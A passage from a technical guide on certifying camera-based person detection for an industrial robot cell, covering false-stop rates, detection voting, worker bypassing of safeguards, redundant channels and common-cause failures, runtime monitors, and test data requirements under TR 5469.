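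| Acceptable false stops | Permitted false-alarm rate per image |
|---|---|
| 3.6 an hour | 10⁻⁴ |
| One a day | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One a week | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The false-alarm rate that would cause one false stop a week happens to equal the cell's miss budget per entry, so the detector would have to be about as reliable at avoiding false alarms as at avoiding misses. The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure, because the empty cell provides over half a million test images a day.

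The table assumes that false alarms are isolated, but a jacket hung on the fence may score 0.6 in every image. This causes only one stop, but the robot cannot restart until someone removes the jacket. The developer should therefore count stops and measure how long they last, instead of counting images. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026) does this for a camera that decides whether a robot may proceed, and treats an unbroken run of unnecessary stop decisions as one episode.

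Their study also shows that false stops can occur even when detection is perfect. They placed simulated robots in video of real pedestrians and tested a rule that considers only the sideways distance between person and robot. Given the exact position of every pedestrian, the rule missed none of 73,026 dangerous events. But depending on the scene and the distance limit, only 5.6 to 31.9 per cent of its stop decisions were necessary, because it also stopped the robot for people far behind or in front of it. No detection threshold would have prevented these stops, so a developer with too many false stops should first check how the system decides that someone is inside the zone.

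Taiwo and Ekechi warn that a detector that misses many people can have a low false-stop count, because a person it misses cannot cause an unnecessary stop. Their real detector, which they had not retrained for the high camera position, found only 43 and 26 per cent of the pedestrians in the two scenes where they used it.

### Requiring several detections

A common way to keep isolated false alarms from stopping the robot is to require several consecutive detections. If the cell's software requires three and false alarms are independent, the chance of a false stop falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹² per image. But the third image comes 0.2 seconds after the first, so the separation distance grows by 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 metres, from 2.38 to 2.70. The time limit for detection rises from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, which gives the detector four usable images instead of two.

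Even with the longer limit, the detector misses more people, because a single missed detection can break the sequence. Requiring k detections in the last n images instead would tolerate gaps. The figures in the table are for a network that misses a person in 1 per cent of images and raises a false alarm in 0.01 per cent, with errors independent from one image to the next.

| Rule | Time limit | Miss rate per entry | False stops |
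|---|---|---|---|
| One detection | 0.3 s | 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 an hour |
| One detection | 0.5 s | 10⁻⁸ | 3.6 an hour |
| Two of the last four images | 0.5 s | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | One in 58 days |
| Two in a row | 0.5 s | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | One in 174 days |
| Three of the last four images | 0.5 s | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | One in 1,600 years |
| Three in a row | 0.5 s | 2 × 10⁻² | One in 4,800 years |

Three in a row is a poor choice because it misses 5,000 times as many people as two of four, which already limits false stops from isolated false alarms to about six a year. With so few false stops, the developer can lower the threshold to miss fewer people. If the lower threshold raises the false-alarm rate per image tenfold, to 10⁻³, the cell still has only 1.7 false stops a day. If it also halves the miss rate per image, the miss rate per entry falls to an eighth, or 5 × 10⁻⁷.

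Real errors are correlated, so the actual figures would be much worse. Voting does not correct errors that persist across images, such as the jacket on the fence or a person whom the network never detects. Other people are detected in only some images, such as a worker half hidden by a pallet. If the network detects this worker in half of the images, independently each time, a single-detection rule fails to detect them within 0.5 seconds in 6 per cent of entries. The figure rises to 31 per cent for two of four and 81 per cent for three in a row. Voting therefore raises the miss rate most for people who are already hard to detect, so the developer has to measure the miss rate with the vote in place.

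Safety laser scanners use the same method, where it is called multiple sampling. According to a copy of the manual for SICK's S3000 scanner on ManualsHive, a setting of three requires three detections in a row before the scanner switches off, to keep insects and welding sparks from stopping the machine. The manual also says that the machine may stop too late if the builder ignores the longer response time. For one model, SICK gives a response time of 80 milliseconds for two scans and 40 more for each further scan, up to 640 milliseconds for 16. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ series* lists response times of 60 to 480 milliseconds. According to The Robot Report, a trade magazine, users often misunderstand the setting and may need a larger protective field when they raise it.

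Each additional scan by SICK's device adds 6.4 centimetres to the separation distance, and each additional image from the cell's camera adds 16. With a camera that takes 30 images a second, two more images would add 11 centimetres instead of 32. But images taken a thirtieth of a second apart are more alike, so the vote would filter out fewer false alarms. Scanners have a further advantage, since an insect is soon gone while a leg in the protective field reflects light in every scan.

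### Slowing first, and thresholds by zone

The system can also respond to weak evidence with a milder action. A single detection could slow the robot at once, and a second detection within the next three images could stop it. A false alarm would then slow the robot for a few seconds, with no need for a reset. If the robot runs at 70 per cent of its speed for five seconds after each of the 58 false alarms, it loses about a minute and a half of work a day instead of 58 minutes.

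The factory cell in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* has a slow-down zone that extends 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the edge of the table, and a light that shows workers whether the robot is slowing or has stopped. The system intervened repeatedly as workers came to load and unload material. Mangler and colleagues propose warning people before they enter the protective zone, because its border is invisible and distracted workers cross it by accident. A warning could prevent unnecessary entries as well as stops, but their paper describes a concept and reports no measurements.

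Slowing the robot could also shorten the separation distance. If the robot brakes at a constant rate, it needs 0.35 seconds to stop from 70 per cent speed instead of 0.5, which saves 24 centimetres. But the shorter distance is only safe if the robot has slowed down. The slow-down then becomes part of the safety function, so the first detection has to meet the same miss limit as the stop. A builder who wants the slow-down only to save time should calculate the distance for full speed.

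Different thresholds by zone are useful for the same reason. In an outer area that only triggers slowing, the developer can choose whichever threshold disturbs production least. Inside the stop zone, it's better to remove the cause of frequent false alarms than to raise the threshold where they occur. For example, if film on the pallet reflects the light, the developer can use matt film or a different lamp. A higher threshold around the pallet would make the detector more likely to miss the worker in grey overalls who kneels there. Zone thresholds also rely on the system's estimate of where someone is, so the system could apply the wrong threshold to a person whose feet the pallet hides.

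Adding a position margin has a similar effect to lowering the threshold. In one scene, Taiwo and Ekechi had the robot stop earlier by twice the expected position error. The share of dangerous moments in which the robot kept moving fell from 40.6 to 15.1 per cent, while the share of time it was stopped unnecessarily rose from 1.1 to 11.7 per cent. With a less accurate method of estimating distance, the same margin caused 2.4 to 3.3 times as many unnecessary stops as the sideways rule. A margin is therefore worthwhile only if the system locates people well.

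### When workers bypass the device

False stops are a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because people disable devices that get in their way. Two German surveys indicate roughly how common such disabling is.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, evaluated 940 questionnaires from 2004, about two thirds of them from inspectors and safety specialists. The respondents estimated that people had bypassed almost 37 per cent of protective devices on machines, permanently or temporarily. The reasons they gave mostly involved time, and 43 per cent of the answers concerned faster work, pressure or higher output. The team also studied 202 actual cases, in which workers who had bypassed a device for one task, such as setting up the machine, usually left it bypassed when the machine returned to automatic operation.

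DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in February 2024, reports a survey of 839 people conducted between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that people bypass safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, permanently on 10 per cent and for certain tasks on 17.2 per cent. Most respondents believed that the practice had declined. The overall estimate is lower than the one from 2004, but the 2004 survey covered metalworking companies, and the later estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6 per cent. The surveys asked different questions, so they can't rule out a change, but they offer little support for a decline in that industry.

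Both surveys collected estimates. DGUV recruited its respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so people interested in the subject were probably overrepresented. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports about 10,000 injuries a year from bypassed devices, but this figure comes from the same survey and is equally rough.

Light curtains and scanners do comparatively well in both surveys. In DGUV's, only 14.9 per cent of respondents thought that people often or permanently bypass protective devices such as light barriers, compared with 45.4 per cent for movable guards. DGUV says this is because such devices hinder work less. A learned detector with 58 false stops a day would lose that advantage. Neither survey covered false stops, so we can't tell from them how many a workforce will tolerate. When DGUV asked what would help, 72.4 per cent chose intelligent safeguards, including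 cameras that can tell people from machinery. This is the strongest argument in the surveys for a learned detector that works well.

Even a short bypass can lead to more unprotected entries than the miss budget allows. A budget of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ misses per entry allows as many unprotected entries as switching off a perfect detector for five seconds a year (2.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the running time). Workers who know the detector is off may be more careful, but a colleague who doesn't know won't be.

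### Machines that are not safe when they stop

The robot arm in the cell is bolted to the floor, and its brake holds it in position when the power goes off, so a false stop wastes time but does not directly endanger anyone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a Siemens study, examines a two-legged robot that carries small objects in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. This robot, by contrast, would fall over if a safety controller cut its power in mid-step. Its safe state is standing still and balancing, which requires power and working software. The researchers call this difference from ordinary machines the "fail-passive gap".

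Braking too hard can also make the robot fall, and if the stop signal arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step first. The team measured 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the stop itself and estimated a worst case of 1.1 seconds from detection to standstill. They interrupted the robot's communication in 12 trials, and the robot came to a stable stand every time. Twelve trials are too few to tell us much about rare falls, and the team left the number of false stops for a follow-up study.

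Each false stop gives such a robot another chance to fall. If one stop in a thousand ended in a fall, 58 false stops a day would cause about 21 falls a year, and stops for people who had really entered would cause about 12 more. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how often the robot has to stop while the reliability of its balance control is unknown.

### How the standards treat the two errors

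The SIL and PL limits apply only to dangerous failures, so a detector that stops the robot every ten seconds could easily satisfy the PFH limit. Standards set no comparable limit for false stops and leave them mainly to the designer. For an outdoor scanner, for example, SICK treats stops caused by rain, insects and leaves as a matter of "availability" and recommends sampling at least four times if the response time permits. The designer may improve availability as long as the machine still meets the safety limit.

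Hazard analyses often have the same asymmetry. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) rates an unwanted protective stop as low risk and a stop request that the robot fails to recognise as high risk. For brief sensor glitches, it recommends waiting for several samples before triggering a stop. That suits glitches, but it would also delay the response to a real person.

The rules address false stops indirectly, through provisions on bypassing, which false stops encourage. The new edition of IEC 62046, the application standard for protective devices, has a clause on the "possibility of defeating". Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, writes that companies must regard a machine with a high incentive for manipulation as unsafe and may not operate it. This obliges designers to keep false stops low but sets no numerical limit.

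### In what order to decide

The most defensible procedure is to fix the miss limit first and then minimise false stops. Statisticians know this order from the Neyman–Pearson test, which caps one kind of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. In the cell, the developer would proceed as follows:

1. Set the miss limit for the detector, per entry and for each listed condition, before seeing any results. If another device covers part of the risk, the limit may be higher than 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.
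2. Find the highest threshold that meets every limit, with the voting rule in place and on people who do not appear in the training data.
3. Run the detector in the real cell for several weeks, without control over the robot, and count the false stops.
4. If there are too many, change the light, the background, the camera, the training data or the size of the zone, and leave the threshold alone.

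One objection to a miss limit is that both errors cause harm, so the developer should minimise the total. Suppose one threshold gives a miss rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 58 false stops a day, while a higher one gives 10⁻⁶ and one false stop a week. At 11,680 entries a year, the higher threshold causes about 0.009 more misses. If the frequent stops lead workers to switch off the detector for ten minutes a year, an expected 0.33 people will enter unprotected in that time. By this calculation, the higher threshold is almost 30 times safer, even though it violates the miss limit.

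The calculation shows that a lower threshold is not always safer, but it depends entirely on the ten minutes, which nobody can measure before the cell is in use. A manufacturer who wants a productive robot could justify almost any miss rate by assuming that workers would otherwise bypass the device. The manufacturer would benefit from that assumption, while the person who enters the cell would bear the risk. An assessor can check a miss limit, at least in principle, but can hardly check a prediction about how many false stops workers will tolerate. The PFH limit also has no exception for devices that would frustrate workers if they met it.

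The objection does justify a second limit. The developer should agree with the operator on a maximum rate of false stops, such as one a week, rather than merely minimise them, and treat a detector that exceeds it as unfit for use. For the humanoid, this limit follows from the hazard analysis, because a fall after an unnecessary stop is itself a hazardous event. If no threshold meets both limits, the detector needs a better trade-off between false stops and missed detections, and until then the builder is better off with a laser scanner and a longer fence.

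## Adding monitors and second channels

If the cell's detector misses one person in 1,000 entries, other measures have to provide the remaining 4,000-fold reduction to meet the budget. Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) describes three architectures for this. A non-AI back-up can take over when a monitor detects a problem, a supervisor can keep the AI's output within safe limits, or several AI components can vote. Under the clause, any one of these is sufficient, but it gives no numbers, so the designer has to work out how much each contributes.

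### A conventional sensor behind the network

In the simplest arrangement, at usage level C, the network only slows the robot, and a safety laser scanner triggers the stop. As long as the scanner covers every entry, the network's misses do not affect safety, and the arrangement fails only if the scanner fails or if something both paths need, such as the contactors, breaks. *Safety Net*, a project page from the German safe-AI research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a similar demonstration in which camera-based person detection assists conventional devices such as light barriers.

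In the example cell, the scanner would stop the robot for every pallet, so the builder has to mute the scanner while a pallet passes. During that time the network is the only protection. If a share s of all entries happens during muting, the overall miss rate is s × p, where p is the network's miss rate.

If 30 pallets a day take 20 seconds each, the scanner is off for 10 minutes of a 16-hour day, about 1 per cent of the time. If people entered at random moments, 1 per cent of entries would fall in those minutes, and the network could miss one person in 40,000 and still meet the budget. But people have a reason to enter when a pallet moves, for example to straighten the load. If one entry in ten happens then, the network can miss only one person in 400,000. A network that misses one person in 1,000 would meet the budget only if no more than about three people a year walked in during muting.

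The builder could also keep the robot still whenever a pallet moves. This loses 10 minutes a day but requires no neural network, so it is the first option to compare with the cost of certifying a learned detector.

### Two channels that can each stop the robot

In a two-channel design, two detectors watch the opening and the safety controller stops the robot if either reports a person, so someone goes undetected only if both detectors miss them. If each detector misses one person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the person in one entry in a million. This is still four times the budget, but it would reduce the number of missed people from twelve a year to one in 86 years.

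The calculation changes if some misses have a common cause. Suppose that in 5 per cent of the cases where one channel misses someone, the cause also defeats the other, as a grey raincoat in front of a grey wall might. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor and write it β:

p(both) ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)² = 0.05 × 10⁻³ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

This result is about 200 times the budget, and the common cause accounts for 98 per cent of it. Adding a third channel with the same weakness removes only the small second term.

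| Arrangement, each channel missing 10⁻³ of entries | Miss rate per entry | Missed people a year | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10⁻³ | 12 | 4,000 times |
| Two channels, independent | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 4 times |
| Two channels, 5% of misses shared | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 | 200 times |
| Three channels, 5% of misses shared by all | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 | 200 times |
| Two channels that must both report a person | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 23 | 7,800 times |

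If the two channels share 5 per cent of their misses (β = 0.05), each can miss at most one person in 200,000 for the pair to meet the budget. That is 20 times (1/β) the miss rate allowed for a single channel.

False stops add up in the same design. If each channel causes one a week, the robot has two a week, so meeting an agreed limit of one a week means each channel can cause only one every two weeks. Requiring both channels to agree before the robot stops would almost eliminate false stops, but it would nearly double the misses, as the last row of the table shows. A conventional second channel also stops the robot for every pallet, unless the builder finds a place or time in which pallets do not trigger it.

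### Why two networks make the same mistakes

A second network may not be independent of the first, even if it is trained separately. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recalls an experiment by Knight and Leveson showing that programs written by separate teams can fail together, though software engineers had hoped they would be independent.

Separately trained networks have more reasons to fail on the same images. People under-represented in one data set tend to be under-represented in the next, because developers draw on the same public collections and photograph the same kinds of volunteers. Some images are also hard for any method because there is little contrast between the person and the background. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) mention a pedestrian detector trained in summer that encounters people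 in winter clothes. They note that a backup sensor does not solve this problem. A second camera would capture the same winter coat and pass the image to a network with the same gap in its training data.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the effect on two simple tasks, recognising handwritten letters and sorting small photographs into ten classes. They trained pairs of networks and calculated the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the two always fail together. Pairs trained on the same images had correlations of 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Separate training images lowered these to about 0.58 and 0.65, while a different architecture or different starting weights made almost no difference. For two networks with the same small error rate p, they derive:

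p(both) ≈ ρ × p + p²

With ρ = 0.6 and p = 10⁻³, the pair in the robot cell would miss 6 × 10⁻⁴ of entries, or seven people a year instead of twelve. That reduction would hardly justify the false stops the second network adds.

These networks were small and wrong in about 10 to 35 per cent of cases, so the exact correlations may not carry over to a good person detector. The correlations could be even higher there, because the networks' errors had a correlation close to 1 on the images they were most certain about and about 0.25 on those they were least certain about. A good detector is certain about most images, so a second network may share the few errors it still makes.

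Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train networks directly for independence, by penalising them for making the same mistake. This reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better than the other methods, but the networks were still far from independent.

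A more recent test used detectors closer to those a developer would buy. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven detectors on images from a driving simulator and counted the errors, both missed objects and false detections, that all members of a group shared. One YOLO detector was wrong on 19 per cent of objects. The shared error rate was 16 per cent when it was paired with an older YOLO model and 8 per cent when it was paired with FCOS, which has a different design. Five detectors of different designs had a shared error rate of 4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for one detector fed by five cameras a few decimetres apart. Design mattered in this test but not in the experiment with letters and photographs, perhaps because the designs here differed much more.

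More varied detectors also agreed less often. All five were right together on only 63 per cent of objects, compared with 81 per cent for the single detector, so letting any one detector stop the robot would cause many more false alarms.

### What counts as evidence of diversity

TR 5469 lists ways to make redundant AI components differ, such as using different teams, labelling rules, problem formulations, training data, hardware, sensors, self-checks and AI techniques. These differences are reasons to expect fewer common errors, but they do not show how many remain. The report also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common cause failures. A simulation includes only conditions its developers anticipated, so it is weakest on the unanticipated conditions that matter here.

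The most direct evidence is a list of people one channel missed, showing whether the other channel detected each of them. If the other channel detected all of 59 such people, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of the people the first channel misses. At one miss in 1,000 entries, collecting 59 misses takes about 59,000 entries, which is five years of normal operation in one cell but feasible with staged entries or many cells.

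Proving enough diversity to meet the budget takes far more data. If each channel misses one person in 10,000, the channels may share at most 0.25 per cent of their misses. To prove this, the tester would need about 1,200 misses with none shared, which takes about 12 million entries. Testing the pair directly would take about as many. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude more generally that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes essentially as much data as testing the system without any argument from redundancy.

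A physical difference between the channels gives a better argument, because an engineer can explain why something that defeats one channel would not affect the other. Radar, for example, does not depend on the colour of overalls or the position of the sun. The engineer still has to list what could defeat both channels, such as a fault in a shared power supply, mounting pole or safety controller, or a pallet that hides a person from both sensors.

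### The freight train assessment

Gleirscher and colleagues assessed an obstacle detector for driverless freight trains that relies heavily on the independence of its parts. It has three modules with two channels each. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network, and each has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. A module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. A voter brakes the train unless all three modules report a clear track.

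A single module misses 0.16 per cent of obstacles, far too many to meet the target. All three together miss a fraction of 0.0016³, or 4.1 × 10⁻⁹. At two demands every 24 hours, that is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ missed obstacles per hour, almost 300 times lower than the limit of 10⁻⁷. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that low-speed freight trains could already be certified with cameras alone. They limit this conclusion to speeds up to 120 km/h because they found no published failure rates for faster trains.

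The result depends on several assumptions:

- Fog, snow and sandstorms can blind all the cameras at once. The assessment sets this case aside, expecting at least one channel of a module to notice shapeless or noisy images and trigger an emergency stop.
- The ordinary software contains no systematic faults that matter, because its developers follow the rules for SIL 4.
- The three modules are independent because their developers train them differently and use different recognition software.
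- The two channels within a module are independent if they pass a statistical test. The test finds the pixels that decided each channel's result, and checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developer retrains the network.

The pixel test seems too weak for its purpose. Two channels can rely on different parts of a fallen tree and still both miss it at dusk, when the whole tree is as dark as the track. Even a perfect test of this kind would not measure how often the channels fail on the same obstacle, which is the only quantity in the formula.

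The hazard rate is also very sensitive to misses that the channels share. With two demands a day, the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows a joint miss rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per demand. One channel misses 4 per cent of demands, so the design meets the limit only if the other five channels all share fewer than one in 33,000 of those misses. If they shared 1 per cent, the hazard rate would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 300 times the limit.

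Gleirscher and colleagues point out that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. They therefore propose certification under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that accounts for failures caused by imperfect learning.

Later railway work has looked for other kinds of evidence. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) examines a European regulation that simplifies approval if a vision system has functions similar to those of the driver it replaces. The comparison needs figures on how well drivers detect obstacles, and few exist. The paper summarises the published ones and describes a data set of reaction times and distances for different speeds, obstacle sizes and colour contrasts. A comparison with drivers would avoid multiplying miss rates, but a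 robot cell has no human lookout, so its natural benchmark is the laser scanner, which is much harder to match.

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) tested two safeguards in a simulated train that has to recognise signals. A "safety shield" accepted signals only at known positions, and a separate checker had to confirm each detection. Both removed false detections of stop signals, but the likelihood of safety-critical situations remained high. The shield and checker together did worse than the shield alone because the checker also rejected stop signals that the network had recognised correctly. In the robot cell, a monitor should therefore only be able to add stops, not cancel them.

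### Person detection at Fraunhofer IKS

The published system most similar to the example cell is a laboratory set-up at Fraunhofer IKS. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes a robot arm in a hall where workers and driverless transport vehicles move freely. The arm must stop for people but keep working when a vehicle passes.

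Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth images from different angles, so that a person hidden from one may be visible to another. Publicly available networks detect people and vehicles. A classical motion detector, which involves no learning, is a fallback for people the networks do not recognise.

The test set consisted of 2,520 images with 7,532 marked people, deliberately including difficult cases such as fully covered or half-hidden workers. The network missed 1,897 of them, about 25 per cent. The team wanted PL b, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and calculated how many images in a row would have to fail:

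0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵, which gives n ≥ 9

Kurzidem and colleagues state that this holds only if the images are statistically independent and the network has no systematic weaknesses. But they found three groups of systematic weaknesses: hidden people, unusual poses such as bending down to tie a shoe, and unexpected appearance such as a fire protection suit. The same weakness can affect successive images, because a person in a fire protection suit is still wearing it nine images later.

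The inequality also compares a probability per person with a rate per hour, which works only if about one person appears each hour. The example cell has a stricter budget per entry, so the same formula gives twelve images. At 10 images a second, these take 1.2 seconds, in which time a person walks 1.9 metres.

The architecture is more convincing than the calculation. A motion detector has different weaknesses from a network, and anyone who crosses the edge of the zone has to move, whatever they are wearing. The detector is much less useful when someone is already inside and kneeling motionless beside a crate, a pose the network may also miss. It also responds to vehicles and pallets, so the builder has to decide what happens when something other than a person moves. If the system ignores motion wherever the network reports a vehicle, a network error can also switch off the fallback. The white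 paper leaves evaluating these countermeasures to the next round of development, so the 25 per cent figure is for the network without them.

### Monitors that watch the network

A runtime monitor is a program that checks the detector during operation and stops the machine when it finds something wrong. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three types of monitor and test them on a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

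An operating-domain monitor checks whether the stated conditions hold. In the cell, it consists of the light sensor and the software that checks time stamps, brightness and floor markers. It can support a firm claim because an engineer can test it by covering the lens or moving the camera and checking whether the robot stops within 0.3 seconds. It misses problems with conditions that nobody listed and faults that fall between its measuring points. For example, a patch of glare between two floor markers may hide a whole person while leaving both markers visible.

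An out-of-distribution monitor measures how much an image differs from the training data, for example by its distance to the most similar training images inside the network. It would support the claim that the robot stops when the detector receives an unfamiliar image. But as Ferreira and colleagues stress, some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones lead to errors. A newly painted floor might stop the robot all day, while a worker in ordinary grey overalls beside a grey crate would look familiar to the monitor even if the detector missed the worker.

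An out-of-model-scope monitor is meant to predict directly whether the detector is wrong. Its developer usually trains it on examples of the detector's successes and failures, so it has the same problem with rare cases as the detector.

When a detector looks for only one kind of object, a monitor that stops the robot for confidence scores between 0.3 and 0.5 has the same effect as a detection threshold of 0.3. It therefore gives the developer no new trade-off between misses and false stops. Many misses also produce no low score for the monitor to detect. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, with incorrect but confident outputs.

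### How many errors monitors catch

If a detector has a miss rate of p and a monitor catches a share c of those misses, the remaining miss rate is p × (1 − c). To bring a miss rate of 10⁻³ within the cell's budget, the monitor would have to catch at least 99.975 per cent of the misses.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) presents a monitor for a car's laser-based object detector. The monitor uses statistics from inside the detector over four consecutive measurements to predict whether the detector has just missed a road user in the area ahead. The detector missed a road user in 918 of 6,019 test measurements. The table gives the false-alarm rate, the share of error-free measurements that trigger an alarm.

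| Share of failures caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | over 90% |

A monitor that raised alarms at random would have equal figures in both columns, so at 99 per cent this one is barely better than chance. Using the detector's confidence instead was worse than chance, probably because busy scenes contain more missed objects and more high-confidence detections. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not as a safety mechanism in its own right.

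*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) monitors a person detector by comparing its internal state with the output of DINO, a large general-purpose image network. A mismatch suggests that the detector has overlooked someone. The monitor was set to reject 5 per cent of the images in which the detector had found everyone. On ordinary photographs, the share of people missed in the accepted images fell from 35.7 to 15.5 per cent, while three standard out-of-distribution methods left about 34.5 per cent missed. In images with rain, snow or fog, the monitor reduced the share only from 33.9 to 28.6 per cent.

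The photographs came from a general collection with many small and half-hidden people, so both the miss rate and the gain may be quite different in a fixed cell. If the gain did carry over, a miss rate of 10⁻³ would fall to 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, still about 1,700 times the budget. At 10 images a second, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would mean 1,800 alarms an hour. The monitor also has to run two large networks on every image, and in the cell a warning that arrives after 0.3 seconds is too late. Zimmermann and colleagues leave speed to later work.

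TR 5469 allows a monitor to use AI, but then requires the developer to justify how independent the monitor is of the main system. Independence is harder to justify for a monitor that reads the detector's internal values, because any image information the detector has lost is also missing from those values.

The tests do not justify claiming more than a small factor for a learned monitor. A developer can still use it to slow the robot, where a false alarm does little harm, or to record unfamiliar images for later review. The cell should have an operating-domain monitor in any case, because the detector's measured miss rate would not apply without one.

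### Limits on speed and workspace

A supervisor can also limit the robot regardless of the network's output. TR 5469 calls this a safety cage. In the cell, a conventional safety controller would measure the robot's speed and position and cut the power if either left its permitted range. The claim is that if the network misses a person, the robot will be moving more slowly or will not reach them.

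A speed limit raises the permitted miss rate by lowering the risk rating in the risk graph. In the earlier slow-robot example, giving people time to step aside only tripled the permitted rate. If the limit also rules out lasting injury, the required level falls to PL a and the permitted miss rate rises to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the original rate. That is still 40 times stricter than one in 1,000, and the robot would be slow all day. TR 5469 notes that simple limits can restrict an AI component so much that it behaves just like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using AI. Limits also fail if the builder calculates them for an empty gripper and the robot then swings a heavy part with a sharp edge.

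A workspace limit costs less. While a pallet moves in and the scanner is muted, the controller can confine the robot to the rear of the cell, at least the separation distance from anyone in the opening. Before the robot returns to the front, the scanner has to show that the area around the parked pallet is clear, because a person who came in with the pallet might still be there. If the robot has enough to do in the rear, it loses no time, and no one's safety depends on the network.

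Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a combination of such measures, developed for the Japanese company Hitachi on the basis of TR 5469. The AI had learned by trial and error to move a simulated robot arm carrying a workpiece past a human worker. The institute added protective, monitoring and checking functions and ran 10,000 scenarios. Each measure raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and all of them together raised it more than any one alone. The safeguards also intervened when the AI would have managed safely without them, which reduced productivity by an amount the institute considers acceptable. The project page gives no rates that could be used in the cell's calculation.

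If the robot can't stay in the rear the whole time, the builder may want to combine several partial measures. Suppose 1 per cent of entries happen during muting, two channels that share 5 per cent of their misses watch the opening, and the robot is out of reach for three quarters of the muted time. If each detector misses one person in 1,000 and the check before the robot returns is in place, the result is 0.01 × 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.25 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is half the budget.

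Multiplying the channels' miss rates is valid only if their misses are independent. Someone who enters during muting is walking beside a pallet that may hide half their body, so each channel will miss more than one in 1,000 of these people, and more of the misses will be common to both. If each channel misses one in 100 and half of those misses are common to both, the result rises to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, about 50 times the budget. The developer therefore has to measure the miss rate on people walking beside pallets, not on everyone who enters the cell.

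## Testing the detector and stating the confidence

A measured miss rate will convince an assessor only if the test was large enough and the developer had no chance to tune the detector to it. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 covers the data for such a test in clause 9.3 and the statistics in clause 10.2.5. The developer derives the test situations from the hazard analysis, collects data that was not used in training and checks that it covers those situations. Before the complete machine is tested, the developer runs the detector on this data once and calculates how high the true miss rate could still be.

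### Deriving the test situations

The table applies the four data criteria of clause 9.3.3 to the robot cell.

| Criterion in TR 5469 | Test data for the robot cell |
|---|---|
| (a) Every hazardous scenario has data | Entries into the empty opening, entries beside a moving pallet, people still inside at restart |
| (b) The data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario | Every listed posture, clothing group and light condition in each scenario |
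| (c) The data are numerous and diverse enough | A number of entries calculated from the permitted miss rate, by many different people |
| (d) Results are stable for inputs that a human would group together | The same decision when an image is slightly darker, more blurred or shifted |

A developer can easily meet criterion (b) on paper without meeting it in practice. If the developer took every picture of a kneeling person on one bright morning, a good result for kneeling people may be due to the light. TR 5469 therefore recommends checking how the other attributes vary within the data for each risk.

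*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents this step for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that stops a simulated car for pedestrians. The project followed AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. The team required the data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and specified what this meant. For example, pedestrians had to appear at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. A matrix links these data requirements to the safety requirements, so a reviewer can see which safety claim loses support if a group of images is missing. Programs then checked the finished data for gaps, such as parts of the picture with too few pedestrians.

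A list of situations contains only what its writers thought of. Willers and colleagues propose a second step, in which a network compresses each image into a short series of numbers and the developer samples this compressed space for kinds of image that the data lack. This can reveal gaps that the specification doesn't name. It probably won't reveal a gap unlike anything the developer has collected, because the network learns its compression from those images.

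### Keeping the test set independent

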